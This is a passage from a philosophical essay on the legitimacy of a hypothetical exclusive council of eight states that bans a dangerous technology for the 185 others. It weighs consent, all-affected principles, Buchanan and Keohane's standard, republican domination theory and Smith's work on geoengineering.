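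Christiano's main international example is the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Rich countries won strong rules on intellectual property and services, but the limits on their farm subsidies, which mattered greatly to poorer countries, proved weak. He cites the trade scholar Richard Steinberg, who reports that the United States received deeper concessions than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper concessions than they received. In some economic models, certain developing countries lost income, at least in the short run. Christiano suggests that open treaty conferences and coalitions of poorer states could reduce the imbalance, much as trade unions do for workers, but he does not think current institutions can remove it.

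Christiano's critic David Álvarez doubts that democracies can negotiate fairly, because they are biased towards their own citizens. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have failed badly on aid, trade and climate change. But he does not think the bias is inevitable, since some rich countries give much more aid than others. Citizens may care about distant compatriots partly because they have to negotiate with them when making laws, and fairer dealings with foreigners might lead citizens to care about them too. If he is right, excluding the 185 would also remove one of the pressures that could make voters in the eight care about them.

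Christiano's account gives the council its best procedural argument. The eight could say that preventing catastrophe is mandatory and that a rival body would split the effort and make everyone less safe. They would then be entitled to pressure a state that ignored strong scientific evidence or wanted others to carry the whole burden. But Christiano leaves it to the community of states, not to a self-appointed group, to judge whether a refusal is unreasonable. The 185 have also never refused a fair offer, since the eight have never made them one. If the council invited them to negotiate and most accepted, it would have a much stronger claim against the few that refused.

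### Who is entitled to a say?

Two principles are often used to decide who should take part. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those the decision claims to bind. The Bundesbank's interest rates affected French workers but did not bind them, so only the all-affected principle would have given them a say.

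The all-affected principle explains the complaint of people who suffer from decisions made elsewhere. But it could give foreigners a say in almost any important national policy, and it is hard to know in advance whom a decision will affect. The all-subjected principle is clearer about who should have a say, but the eight could escape it by dropping their ban and running dangerous experiments at home. They would then expose everyone to the risk without subjecting anyone abroad to a rule.

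Both principles give the 185 a say in the ban. The principles differ over the licences that the council issues to its own members, which account for at least some of the remaining 0.3% annual risk. The 185 are not subject to those licensing decisions but could die because of them, so only the all-affected principle gives them a say in how much risk the eight may take.

Lefkowitz denies that affected interests are enough to require global democracy. If people can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings, each group may choose whether to live under common laws. Two countries can decline to form a common market without wronging each other. He thinks the common rules that states must accept at present are mostly those that protect their independence, such as the bans on aggressive war and intervention, and rules about who is responsible for cross-border pollution. A technology that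 could kill people everywhere seems to require common rules too, because no country can protect itself by limiting its dealings with others.

People who need a common rule may not all need an equal say in it. Laura Valentini argues that influence should be proportional to what each person has at stake, and that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than residents of the United Kingdom. Lefkowitz replies that although Bangladeshis may prefer a lower limit on warming, people in both countries have an equal long-term interest in setting the right one. Valentini's other example is disabled people's access to public spaces. Lefkowitz similarly argues that everyone has an interest in using these spaces, so everyone should start with an equal say, and disabled people should get more only if the majority persistently ignores them.

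Christiano also thinks that power should be proportional to stakes, and that stakes in most international matters are too unequal for a global vote. He argues that negotiation handles unequal stakes better, because states put more time and energy into the agreements that matter most to them. Lefkowitz replies that representatives in a global parliament could do the same. He thinks the real advantage of negotiation is that states can turn down agreements they do not need.

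The council allows neither an equal vote nor the freedom to decline. On Lefkowitz's reasoning, people everywhere have a roughly equal stake in preventing the catastrophe, which supports an equal say over how much risk to accept. Valentini's principle might justify giving extra influence to countries that badly need cheap power. Neither view supports giving all the influence to states that already have the technology.

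### Eckersley on small climate groups

Real climate negotiations raise the same problem. The Maldives could lose much of its land to rising seas, but it has little geopolitical power, so a small group of major emitters would probably leave it out. According to the Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013), defenders of small groups answer that an undemocratic climate deal is better than none.

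Eckersley (2012), in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, calls negotiations confined to the major emitters "elitist, procedurally unjust, and likely to be self-serving". The charge that they are likely to be self-serving depends on the results, so a group could rebut it by making deep cuts in its own emissions. The charge of procedural injustice would remain, because the countries facing the worst damage would still have had no part in deciding how much damage to allow.

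But Eckersley also concedes that negotiations open to every country are unlikely to produce a treaty in time. Delay does the most harm to the vulnerable countries that open negotiations are supposed to include. A faster agreement among a few states could give those countries more substantive justice, meaning a fairer division of benefits and harms, than a fair process that came too late. Defenders of climate clubs rely on this possibility when they argue that results can outweigh exclusion.

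Eckersley's Climate Council is meant to avoid both problems by keeping the group small but giving seats to the most vulnerable countries. The council of eight could similarly add four seats for the states that the ban or a catastrophe would hurt most, and let the 185 choose who fills them. The group would still be small, and the eight would have to defend their licences to people who bear the risk without sharing the profits.

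## How can results and procedure be combined in one standard?

A council could save millions of lives without giving extra seats to the states most at risk, and giving them those seats would not guarantee that it did its job well. The standard Buchanan and Keohane proposed in 2006 accounts for both possibilities. It combines the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights with three substantive criteria: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity. It also requires epistemic virtues, their term for features that let outsiders find out how an institution performs and challenge its aims.

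They offer this standard only "for the time being". Global institutions are new, and people have only recently begun to think about what justice requires of them, so the standard may become more demanding.

### Rights, benefits and integrity

Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights. Because people disagree about longer lists, Buchanan and Keohane hold institutions only to the least controversial rights: physical security, subsistence and liberty, which at least rules out slavery and forced occupations. They also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty to do something just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. A trade organisation that could afford to vaccinate every child does not become illegitimate by failing to do so, unless someone can show that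 this was its responsibility.

An institution fails on comparative benefit if an alternative could do significantly better and is feasible, morally acceptable and reachable without excessive transition costs. The existing institution does not have to be the best imaginable, because stability has value. But if it could easily improve and never does, that suggests its leaders are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and whose members included notorious human rights abusers.

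Institutional integrity concerns the gap between what an institution does and what it claims to do. In the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food while sanctions were in force. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that UN bodies did not follow their own accountability procedures. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

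Comparative benefit measures how useful an institution is now, and integrity is some evidence of whether it will stay useful. An institution that ignores its own rules may be doing good now, but outsiders have little reason to expect that to continue when its goals or circumstances change.

The three criteria count by degree. Buchanan and Keohane borrow the term "counting principles" from Rawls: the more of the criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution may even fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if three conditions hold:

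- No feasible alternative institution is available.
- Having no institution at all would be "sufficiently grim".
- There is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct its fault.

An institution without integrity might qualify as legitimate if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives were worse. Gradually liberalising trade would not excuse an institution's human rights abuses. An emergency alone is not enough for the exception, because the danger excuses a fault only when the institution is likely to correct it.

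### Why openness stands in for facts outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can find out whether democracies have consented to an institution, but the substantive criteria are harder to check. The institution's officials usually know most about whether it respects rights, follows its procedures and does better than the alternatives, and they may have reasons to withhold that information. People also disagree about what the institution's aims should be. Buchanan and Keohane think broad transparency helps with both problems.

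Informing only an institution's official overseers is not enough. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this does little for people in borrowing countries. Under broad transparency, campaigners and researchers can also use the information to argue that the wrong people are overseeing the institution or that its standards are wrong. Officials must publicly justify their most important policies and enable critics to respond in time. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedures of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it.

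Outsiders can also use broad transparency as a substitute for facts they cannot observe. They may find it very hard to prove that an institution is breaking its own rules, but they can more easily see whether it answers questions about those rules. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car. If the seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong. Similarly, an institution that persistently withholds the information needed to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

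Outsiders may also know things that officials do not. One group might have evidence of damage in a village, another the institution's accounts, and a third the expertise to connect them. Officials cannot predict when someone will combine this information, so they have a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be watching. Buchanan and Keohane are thinking of fields such as human rights and the environment, where many independent groups monitor institutions. This pressure would probably be weaker in a field where most of the experts worked for the institution or the companies it licensed.

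Transparency is less reliable evidence when an institution has a good reason for secrecy. Officials who handle a dangerous technology might refuse to publish a design because it would help someone cause a disaster, so outsiders could infer little about misconduct from that refusal. Openness can also make negotiators less flexible, which is one argument for small groups. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat transparency as a very strong presumption that other considerations can override.

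### A climate club that any state can join

Buchanan revised the theory in a 2018 essay, *Institutional Legitimacy*. He called his new version the metacoordination view, because people need to agree on which institution to support before it can help them coordinate anything else. On this view, an institution is legitimate if it is morally worthy of support, which requires that the benefits of giving it power outweigh the risks.

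Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024), in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*, apply this view to climate clubs. In the clubs they study, a few enthusiastic countries agree to cut emissions by more than their own interests require, then use rewards and penalties to persuade others to join. Any country can join if it accepts the terms, such as spending 1% of its national income each year on reducing climate change. Each new member makes joining more attractive to others. In earlier computer simulations by Hovi and others, such clubs could grow until they were very effective if they had a suitable design and the right founders.

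Huseby and colleagues judge the club by five criteria:

- It respects basic human rights.
- It provides a comparative benefit.
- It has institutional integrity.
- Its penalties are proportionate.
- It has sound procedures for handling disagreement.

They treat only comparative benefit as strictly necessary. How far the club must meet the other criteria depends on what would happen without the club.

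Buchanan also required an institution to have an acceptable origin. Huseby and colleagues drop this criterion because they do not think the history of an institution matters if the institution now respects rights and provides a large benefit. If a climate club had begun through force and conquest but was now cutting emissions substantially, its past would be unfortunate but would not justify withdrawing support.

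They add proportionality, a principle familiar from the ethics of war, because the club penalizes countries that have not joined. They think a penalty can reasonably equal the difference between a country's fair share of the effort and what it contributes. If its fair share is $10 billion a year and it spends $4 billion, the penalty could be $6 billion, so that staying out costs as much as joining. Trade sanctions are easier to justify than seizing a country's natural resources or occupying unpopulated land, because those violate its sovereignty more directly.

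The club's procedures must also give countries a fair chance to argue about costs. A flat rate of 1% might seem unfair to a poor country that has emitted little. Huseby and colleagues want members to review the entry price regularly, justify it openly and keep the bargaining power of rich states out of the discussion.

The club also has to be compared with the existing institution, the Paris Agreement. A club that weakened the agreement would be legitimate only if the two together achieved substantially more than the agreement had alone. A small improvement would not be enough, because a new club could collapse and leave only a weakened agreement.

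Huseby and colleagues imagine a disarmament club to show that a valuable institution need not be democratic. Russia, China and Iran commit themselves to substantial nuclear disarmament and encourage other nuclear powers to join. They offer preferential trade agreements to those that join and impose mild sanctions on those that don't. Huseby and colleagues think it would be odd to call this club illegitimate merely because it was undemocratic, and wrong to interfere with it. They concede that the example is probably convincing in large part because disarmament is important.

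The founders' sacrifice also seems to matter. If the three countries kept their weapons and punished everyone else for having them, the world might end up with just as few weapons, but the club would be much harder to defend. That version is closer to the council of eight, whose members keep a technology they forbid to others.

Huseby and colleagues conclude, against Eckersley, that penalties are a bigger problem for the legitimacy of climate clubs than exclusion. Their conclusion does not directly apply to a closed body. Any state can escape a climate club's penalties by meeting its conditions for entry, and can then help change the club's terms, whereas the 185 states outside the council cannot join it or help change its terms from within.

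Their reason for ignoring an institution's origin is also weaker for a closed body. Countries that later join a climate club can correct some of its founders' mistakes, but the eight chose themselves as members, and that choice still determines who has a vote.

### Trade-offs, power and function

A standard that treats legitimacy as a matter of degree does not clearly separate legitimate institutions from illegitimate ones. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, makes this criticism of Buchanan and Keohane, and adds that their criteria describe good governance, which requires more than legitimacy does. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since a precise formula would require deciding how many lives are worth the consent of one democracy. But a state deciding whether to close a laboratory must either obey or not, so it needs to know whether it should.

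Choe also thinks the standard leaves out important parts of fair procedure. In the United States, laws against predatory lending and discrimination protect a poor customer who borrows from a local bank, but a poor country that borrows from the World Bank has no comparable protection. Choe would require fair dealing, impartial review of an institution's decisions, and a way to enforce its obligations. Buchanan and Keohane partly address enforcement by suggesting that civil society monitor institutions and national legislatures impose sanctions. This works best when the legislature belongs to a member state whose money or cooperation the institution needs.

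Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, asks who the comparative benefit is for. An institution that prevented irregular migration might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries but harm the migrants themselves. A different institution might do the reverse. Better information about the effects would not settle which institution was better, because people would still disagree about whose interests should count. He argues that Buchanan and Keohane too often treat such conflicts as a lack of knowledge, which makes transparency look like a solution.

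He finds a similar gap in their requirement of democratic consent, which leaves open whether India and Iceland should count equally. Karlsson Schaffer suggests treating their criteria as a list of separate values that may have no common scale. People would then have to use political judgement when these values conflict. This makes the standard's limits clearer, but it does not meet Choe's demand for a clear threshold.

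Scherz's *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power* gives a more definite answer by making the requirements for legitimacy depend on an institution's power. Buchanan's revised theory weighs the risks of empowering an institution against the benefits, but Scherz thinks it needs to specify more clearly what those risks are and who bears them. Her account focuses on autonomy, which includes people's control over their own lives and over the rules they live under.

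Scherz distinguishes three levels of institutional power based on the range of issues an institution covers, how important those issues are to people's lives, whether its rules apply directly or only after states adopt them, and its actual impact. Institutions at every level must provide comparative benefits and broad transparency. Each higher level adds further requirements to those of the level below.

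| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as the International Telecommunication Union | Not violate them | Continuing consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium, such as the World Trade Organization | Make an active effort not to undermine them | A way for people affected to challenge rules and actions | A right to be consulted |
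| High, such as the European Union | Protect people against abuses by others | Representation through democratic states | Participation rights for states and individuals |

Scherz judges institutions by the power they actually have, regardless of their official documents. If a state could in theory reject a rule but would suffer so much that it has no real choice, the rule counts as applying directly. Two institutions with identical treaties could therefore face different requirements if only one controlled something poor countries could not do without.

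Scherz also differs from Buchanan and Keohane on why procedures matter. Buchanan and Keohane value transparency largely because it helps outsiders judge whether an institution is meeting the other criteria. For Scherz, accountability and participation are part of what makes an institution legitimate, because they give people some control over its power. They would still be needed even if there were perfect evidence of good results.

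The two approaches conflict when an institution is both very powerful and very useful. Buchanan and Keohane expect less of an institution when its benefits are valuable and the alternatives are bad. Scherz expects more as its power grows, and treats comparative benefit as a minimum requirement. A defender of the council could reply that a catastrophe would destroy people's autonomy along with their lives, so preventing one should count heavily even on Scherz's account. That is a good reason to have a powerful institution, but not a reason to deny the people under it any control over what it does.

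The political theorist Eva Erman argues that the requirements for legitimacy depend on an institution's function. Scherz also allows that a court may need less accountability because its purpose is to judge impartially. On such a view, the council might owe the 185 different things in different parts of its work. Its inspectors might owe them only impartial reports. The case for including the 185 is much stronger when the council decides how much risk the world should accept, because that is closer to making law.

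### Scoring the council of eight

The council starts with a strong presumption against it because the 80 democracies it excludes have not consented to it, but good results might still count in its favour.

The council would probably pass the test of minimal moral acceptability if it enforced the ban without harming civilians or cutting off their food. Its refusal to share medical uses of the technology is harder to judge. The warning about duty dumping implies that an institution should not be blamed merely for failing to provide a treatment, but the council also stops other countries from making the treatment themselves. If people died as a result, critics could argue that the council was violating their right to physical security. The council would answer that it was protecting the same right by preventing a catastrophe.

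Comparative benefit depends on whose lives are counted. Suppose half of the world's 8 billion people live in the eight member states, and a catastrophe would kill half of humanity, with deaths spread evenly. If the annual risk were 0.32% under an open treaty and 0.3% under the council, the treaty would lead to 800,000 more expected deaths a year, half of them in the other 185 states. But suppose the treaty also allowed medical uses that saved 800,000 lives a year in those 185 states, and the 0.32% already included any risk from those uses. Expected deaths worldwide would then be the same under both arrangements, but the treaty would mean 400,000 fewer deaths a year in the 185 states and 400,000 more in the eight.

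The risks of transition could favour keeping the council even if the treaty were clearly better. If replacing the council left the world without either institution for two years, the annual risk would return to 0.5%, causing 16 million additional expected deaths. A treaty that then saved a million more lives a year than the council would take 16 years to offset them. If the eight could have set up the treaty just as quickly as the council, the council might have failed the test when it was founded and passed it later only because replacing it had become dangerous. Without a criterion about origins, it is hard to fault the eight for this.

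Integrity depends on how the council treats its own members. Suppose it barred the 185 from any experiment with more than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but licensed its members' companies to run experiments with a one-in-100,000 chance. It would then accept ten times as much risk when its own members profited. This would resemble the favouritism that Stone found at the IMF, and would cast doubt on the council's claim to protect everyone. The council would do much better on this criterion if it applied the same limit to all.

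The council could meet part of the proportionality requirement by publishing its penalties in advance and lifting them as soon as a state stopped the forbidden activity. But Huseby and colleagues measure a penalty against what a country would contribute as its fair share of a common effort. The eight keep the technology under licensing rules, while the 185 have to give it up completely, so a penalty that enforces this arrangement makes outsiders contribute more than members.

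The council's procedures could be partly sound. It might publish its inspection reports, explain its decisions and respond to criticism, keeping secret only what would help someone build something dangerous. But Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's basic terms. The most obvious challenge would be to the list of members, which the council has made permanent.

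Suppose the council respects rights, applies its limits equally, publishes what it safely can and saves more lives than any feasible alternative. It would then meet all three of Buchanan and Keohane's substantive criteria, but it would still lack the consent of 80 democracies and refuse to reconsider its membership. Their standard leaves open whether it would be legitimate. The council would do somewhat better under the criteria that Huseby and colleagues use, which do not require democratic consent, though the unequal burden would still count against it.

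On Scherz's account, the council would fail even with these favourable facts. A ban on a technology that provides energy and medicine affects people's lives too much for the council to count as a low-power institution. At the medium level, it would have to consult those affected about its decisions and let them challenge those decisions. It would be a high-power institution for states that could not survive its trade sanctions, and would have to let them take part.

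The exception for grim circumstances might not make the council legitimate. A 22% chance of catastrophe over fifty years is grim, and there might be no feasible alternative. But the council would also have to show that it was willing to correct its faults, which is hard to do when its members chose to exclude the 185 states and benefit from excluding them. The members could begin to show that they are willing by publishing a safety standard and a date from which any state that met the standard could join.

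## Does a well-meaning exclusive body still dominate the states outside it?

Until the eight opened their council to others, the 185 excluded states would depend on their goodwill. Suppose the eight apply their limits fairly, punish nobody without cause and want what is best for the world. Republican political theory, which dates back to ancient Rome, implies that the 185 would still be unfree, because they would live under a power they do not control.

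### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, explains the idea with the example of a slave whose kindly master may go for years without beating him or even giving him an order. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is largely free, which Pettit thinks cannot be right. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), he says that for the Romans, having a master meant *dominatio*, or subjection, even if the master never interfered. A free person was a citizen whom the law protected against such power in the choices central to human life.

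A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them and they have no control over that power. The kindly master therefore dominates even though he does not interfere, and some interference involves no domination. In one of Pettit's examples, a person who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks for it back only at a day's notice. The friend interferes by refusing to hand over the key at once, but the drinker still controls that interference.

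If freedom is non-interference, the council's ban removes as much freedom as an identical ban in a treaty that all 193 states control, because both close off the same options. On the republican view, the treaty could leave the 185 states outside the council free, but the council would dominate them even if it lifted its ban, as long as it kept the power to reimpose it.

### From persons to peoples

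Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the same test to a world of many states. No state should dominate its own people, and no outside agency should dominate a people as a corporate body, a group organised to decide and act as one. He counts international agencies among the possible dominators, along with other states and multinational corporations. The council could therefore be guilty of domination even though it is an international organisation and not an empire.

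Some of Pettit's critics think he focuses too much on identifiable culprits. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni (2016), in *What is a Free State?*, start from the unchecked power that globalisation creates, which gives states and private actors new opportunities to dominate states. If companies can move abroad whenever a parliament raises taxes, voters lose some control over tax policy even though no foreign government has given an order. According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, a paper on the republican debate, Laborde and Ronzoni regard international institutions as necessary to prevent domination among states, but insist that states must control them. This supports an international body to govern the council's technology, but not one that only eight states control.

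James Bohman doubts that control by states is enough. In *Democracy Across Borders* (2007), he argues that some states have responded to their growing dependence on each other by strengthening their borders and centralising authority, which has not worked. Others have delegated authority to agents beyond the state and then struggled to control them. Bohman replaces the single national people with many overlapping *dêmoi* (Greek for "peoples"). *Agency, political economy, and the transnational democratic ideal* (2010) summarises his minimum for democracy as including freedom from domination and the freedom to start effective democratic deliberation across borders.

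Suppose patients in thirty of the 185 states need a treatment that the council forbids, but none of their governments will raise the matter. Giving every government a vote would largely meet Laborde and Ronzoni's demand, but Bohman would also want the patients themselves to be able to put the treatment on the council's agenda.

### Is the council's power really out of the excluded states' control?

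The republican objection to the council has four premises:

1. The council can interfere with the excluded states.
2. The excluded states do not control that power.
3. Power that people do not control dominates them, even if its holders use it well.
4. Domination defeats an institution's right to rule, or at least weakens it.

The council's record plays no part in this argument, so its members cannot answer it by pointing to lives saved.

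The council can interfere with some excluded states more than others. Patrick Taylor Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, defines domination as the exercise of arbitrary superior power. Superiority is relative, so a very powerful state can be dominated by a stronger one, and a weak state may escape domination because nobody can reach it. Smith adds that slave-owners' power seldom comes from their own strength, and that they rely on armed overseers, property law and ties to other owners. The council's power would similarly come mainly from its members' markets and armed forces. An excluded state with a large economy might be able to retaliate against sanctions, and would have much less to fear than a small exporter.

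The council makes it easier for the eight to use these markets and armies as a single threat, even though they had them before they founded it. Suppose a small state sells 60% of its exports to the eight, in equal shares. Without the council, a quarrel with one of them would put 7.5% of its exports at risk, and it could look to the other seven for new buyers. The council can put all 60% at risk with one decision.

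It is less obvious that a state can be a victim of domination. A state has no life of its own to lead, so any wrong done to it must ultimately be a wrong to people. One answer is that citizens of a democracy govern themselves partly through their state. If the council can overrule a parliament's energy policy, the country's voters have less control over how they live. This does not explain how the council could wrong people in a dictatorship, who had no such control to lose. But they live under the council's power as well as their ruler's, so they would have a complaint of their own even if the council might reasonably ignore his.

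The claim that the 185 have no control is easiest to challenge if the council listens to them. A slave may learn how to put the master in a good mood, but this influence lasts only as long as the master chooses to listen. Consultation gives the 185 the same kind of influence if the eight may ignore what they hear. Control does not require a veto, however. No citizen of a democracy can block a law alone, and Pettit asks that citizens share equally in controlling the government.

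Republicans also disagree about whether rules can substitute for control. Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, counts power as arbitrary only when no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. Suppose the council could impose sanctions only after an independent tribunal had found a violation. On Lovett's account, this would reduce domination even though the 185 had no part in writing the rule. For Pettit, it would matter who can change the rule. If the eight could repeal it among themselves, it would protect the 185 only while the eight found it convenient, and Lovett might then doubt that it was an effective constraint. Partial control is therefore worth having, but its value depends on whether the eight can take it back.

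### Why object to power that nobody misuses?

Smith answers this question with the example of a benevolent dictator who reliably follows the correct principles of justice. In one sense she does not act arbitrarily, because she has good reasons for everything she does. But Smith thinks justice requires more. Her power is still arbitrary in his sense because she decides whether to keep following those principles, and no institution makes her answer to the people she rules.

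Philosophers who define freedom as non-interference, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the probability of interference can explain what is wrong here without a separate idea of domination. If the council had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of turning against an excluded state, the risk over fifty years would be about 5%. On their view, the state's freedom would be reduced by roughly that much, and a truly kind council would take away very little freedom beyond what the ban itself removes.

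A republican can reply that uncontrolled power changes how people behave even when its holders do nothing. A state that hopes for a medical exemption from the ban may stop criticising the members' trade policies, even though nobody has ordered it to. But Carter and Kramer can count this loss as well, since the state can no longer both speak freely and be sure of keeping its chance of an exemption. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns an extreme case, in which the 185 know for certain that the council will never abuse its power or take offence. Republicans think the 185 would still have a complaint, because they would owe their safety from abuse to the members' character and not to their own standing.

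The premise that the mere ability to interfere is domination may also prove too much. Any hundred states could join together and ruin one small country, so on this premise every country is always dominated by every coalition that might form against it, and no reform could free it. The most natural reply is that such a coalition would first have to overcome its members' rivalries and the law, while the council already has a staff, a set of penalties and a standing order. This seems right, but it concedes to the critics that organised power is worse partly because its holders are more likely to use it.

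### Does domination cancel the right to rule?

For Pettit, a state is legitimate only if its people share control over the power it exercises, so domination defeats legitimacy whatever else the state achieves. Smith makes the more modest claim that domination gives everyone "at least a pro tanto reason to act", meaning a reason that others might outweigh. Buchanan and Keohane, who let the strength of an institution's claim vary with several criteria, could treat domination as one more factor that weakens it.

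The two positions are closer than they look. The council could be right to stop a reckless experiment without gaining a right to be obeyed, like a passer-by who takes a drunk driver's keys. Domination is a direct objection to the claim that the 185 states outside the council owe it obedience. In deciding whether to dissolve the council, though, the world could reasonably weigh domination against the lives at stake.

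### Protection from whoever builds the technology

The eight can use the republican argument to defend the council. Without it, they might say, any government or company that built the technology could coerce the rest of the world, and the 185 would have even less control over that builder than they have over the council. If twenty states would otherwise build the technology, the council would leave the 185 with one potential master instead of twenty. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit himself treated non-domination as a goal for institutions to promote, which seems to allow a little domination if it prevents much more.

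Republican theorists have faced this problem in thinking about the state. A government protects weak citizens from strong neighbours, but to do so it needs more power than any neighbour has. Pettit calls domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by public authorities *imperium*. A state that ended *dominium* by practising *imperium* would only give its people a new master, so they must control the state that protects them. By the same reasoning, eight states should not keep control of the council if a body under wider control could do the same job.

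The eight council members are also among the states that have built the technology, so while the council may restrain the twenty others, it leaves the 185 exposed to its own members' laboratories. If the main danger is a laboratory accident rather than blackmail, the council's defenders have to appeal less to freedom and more to safety. Fewer accidents would save lives, but a country can be safer and still have no say over the power that protects it.

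The republican answer is weakest where no body under wider control is feasible. If the choice really were between the eight and nothing, it would be hard to tell the 185 to accept a higher chance of catastrophe to avoid having a master. A republican could say that the council was the lesser evil, and that the 185 should cooperate with it for now without conceding its right to be obeyed. People in a civil war accept a warlord's protection on much the same terms. But the eight would have to show that the alternatives were impossible, not just less advantageous to themselves.

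### Who may cool the planet?

Solar geoengineering, which Smith has written about, is a close parallel to the council because a few states could make a decision for everyone in the name of preventing a disaster. The best-known method would spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. It could cool the planet within months, and it might be cheap enough for a medium-sized country or a group of small ones. It could also disrupt rainfall, most likely in Africa and Asia, and threaten food and water supplies for millions of people. If the spraying suddenly stopped while greenhouse gases were still high, temperatures would rise very quickly, which is known as termination shock.

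Smith thinks high-emitting countries already dominate low-emitting ones. The high emitters are richer and less vulnerable to warming, and no climate agreement can succeed without them. The lowest emitters have little to bargain with, since cutting their emissions would hardly affect the climate. He therefore describes even the Paris Agreement as a decision by the powerful for the weak, even on optimistic assumptions about its results. If the high emitters cut their emissions out of goodwill, the low emitters would suffer less damage but would still depend on that goodwill.

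Smith then imagines Oceania, a moderately wealthy island nation that rising seas will destroy before international climate policy can save it. It could survive by spraying particles itself. He concludes that this would not be self-defence. Some of the emissions that threaten Oceania come from people escaping severe poverty, who have a good claim to emit, and spraying would redirect the danger onto innocent people elsewhere. He also doesn't think it would be civil disobedience. Civil rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters broke laws that protected an unjust privilege, whereas Oceania would be damaging food and water supplies to which people have a just claim. Protesters also show respect for the law by accepting punishment, but no international legal system reliably punishes states.

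Smith compares Oceania's action to a revolution, which violates some people's legitimate claims in order to change an unjust set of power relations. He thinks this can be justified, but only under strict conditions:

- The revolution must actually succeed in reducing domination. Good intentions and good odds are not enough.
- Its leaders must be sincere and public about their aims.
- They must bring the people likely to suffer into the decisions.
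- They must be willing to give up some of their own advantages to reduce that suffering.

For example, Oceania might have to choose a smaller dose of particles so that other countries lose less rain, and spend more on sea walls instead. Until the revolution succeeds, the people it threatens do nothing wrong by resisting it.

On these terms Oceania may not act alone, although it is a victim of the problem and faces destruction. The eight have a weaker case because they profit from the technology that creates the danger, which puts them closer to the high emitters than to Oceania. Smith says that merely preventing climate damage is not enough to justify geoengineering as revolutionary, and by the same reasoning, preventing the catastrophe would not be enough to justify the eight as revolutionaries. They would also have to change the relations of power, but a permanent list of members preserves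 them.

His account still helps the council's defenders, because it allows that a small group can do grave harm to innocent people and turn out to have been justified. But the success condition is hard to apply in advance, since a government deciding this year whether to obey the council cannot wait thirty years to learn whether the council has reduced domination.

### Lending a permission to those who can use it

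The states with the best claim to use geoengineering are usually the least able to do it. Smith calls this the permission-capability asymmetry in *Who May Geoengineer II*. The Marshall Islands may have a strong moral claim to act but have no engineering industry, while rich countries have the engineers but a much weaker claim. Helping poor countries develop their own expertise would be attractive but difficult, and some states are too small for it to be feasible. Smith therefore considers whether vulnerable states could delegate geoengineering to someone with the means to do it, much as Estonia entrusts part of its defence to NATO because it cannot defend itself against Russia alone.

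Delegation works only if the delegating state keeps what Smith calls "substantive control". He asks whether the Marshall Islands could really control an agent as powerful as SpaceX or the European Union. His suggestions include staged payments, regular independent audits and transparent decisions. A private company would probably be an acceptable agent only if the states that hired it owned part of the enterprise. States could also delegate some tasks and keep others, just as a country might leave nuclear deterrence to its allies but run its own air defences.

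This offers the eight a better model than a permanent list. The 185 could ask them to carry out inspections, which need laboratories and trained staff, but still help decide how much risk the world should accept. The eight would still do most of the skilled work. But the 185 have not asked the council for anything, whereas Estonia asked to join NATO, so the eight cannot claim to be agents of the 185 just because the work is needed.

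### What would count as control?

One form of control is contestation, the power to challenge a decision and have it changed if the challenge succeeds. Pettit has long argued that elections alone cannot protect minorities, and that people must also be able to contest what their government does. The body that hears the challenge must not answer to the eight alone, and its rulings must bind them. If the 185 could appeal against a sanction but the eight could overrule the verdict, the appeal would be another kind of consultation.

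Exit is the ability to leave a relationship with bearable consequences. A worker with savings and other job offers has less to fear from a bad-tempered employer than one who would go hungry. The 185 never joined the council, so for them exit would have to mean escaping its ban and its penalties. Letting them build the technology anyway would defeat the purpose of having any such body. Christiano's account would allow a safer form of exit, in which a state could leave the council's system for another that met the same safety standard. That could free the 185 from the council's orders, but the experiments it licenses the eight to run could still affect them. They would need some other kind of control over those licences.

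Countervailing power is the ability to make the other side suffer consequences for ignoring you. Smith thinks geoengineering could give Oceania such power. With a way to protect itself, Oceania would no longer have to plead with the high emitters, much as peasants who had seized land could negotiate better wages. It could also threaten to stop spraying, which would cause termination shock, a rapid warming that no country could easily cope with. Smith compares this threat to mutually assured destruction and thinks it could force the high emitters to cut their emissions. The threat may not be very believable, because the warming would hit Oceania as well.

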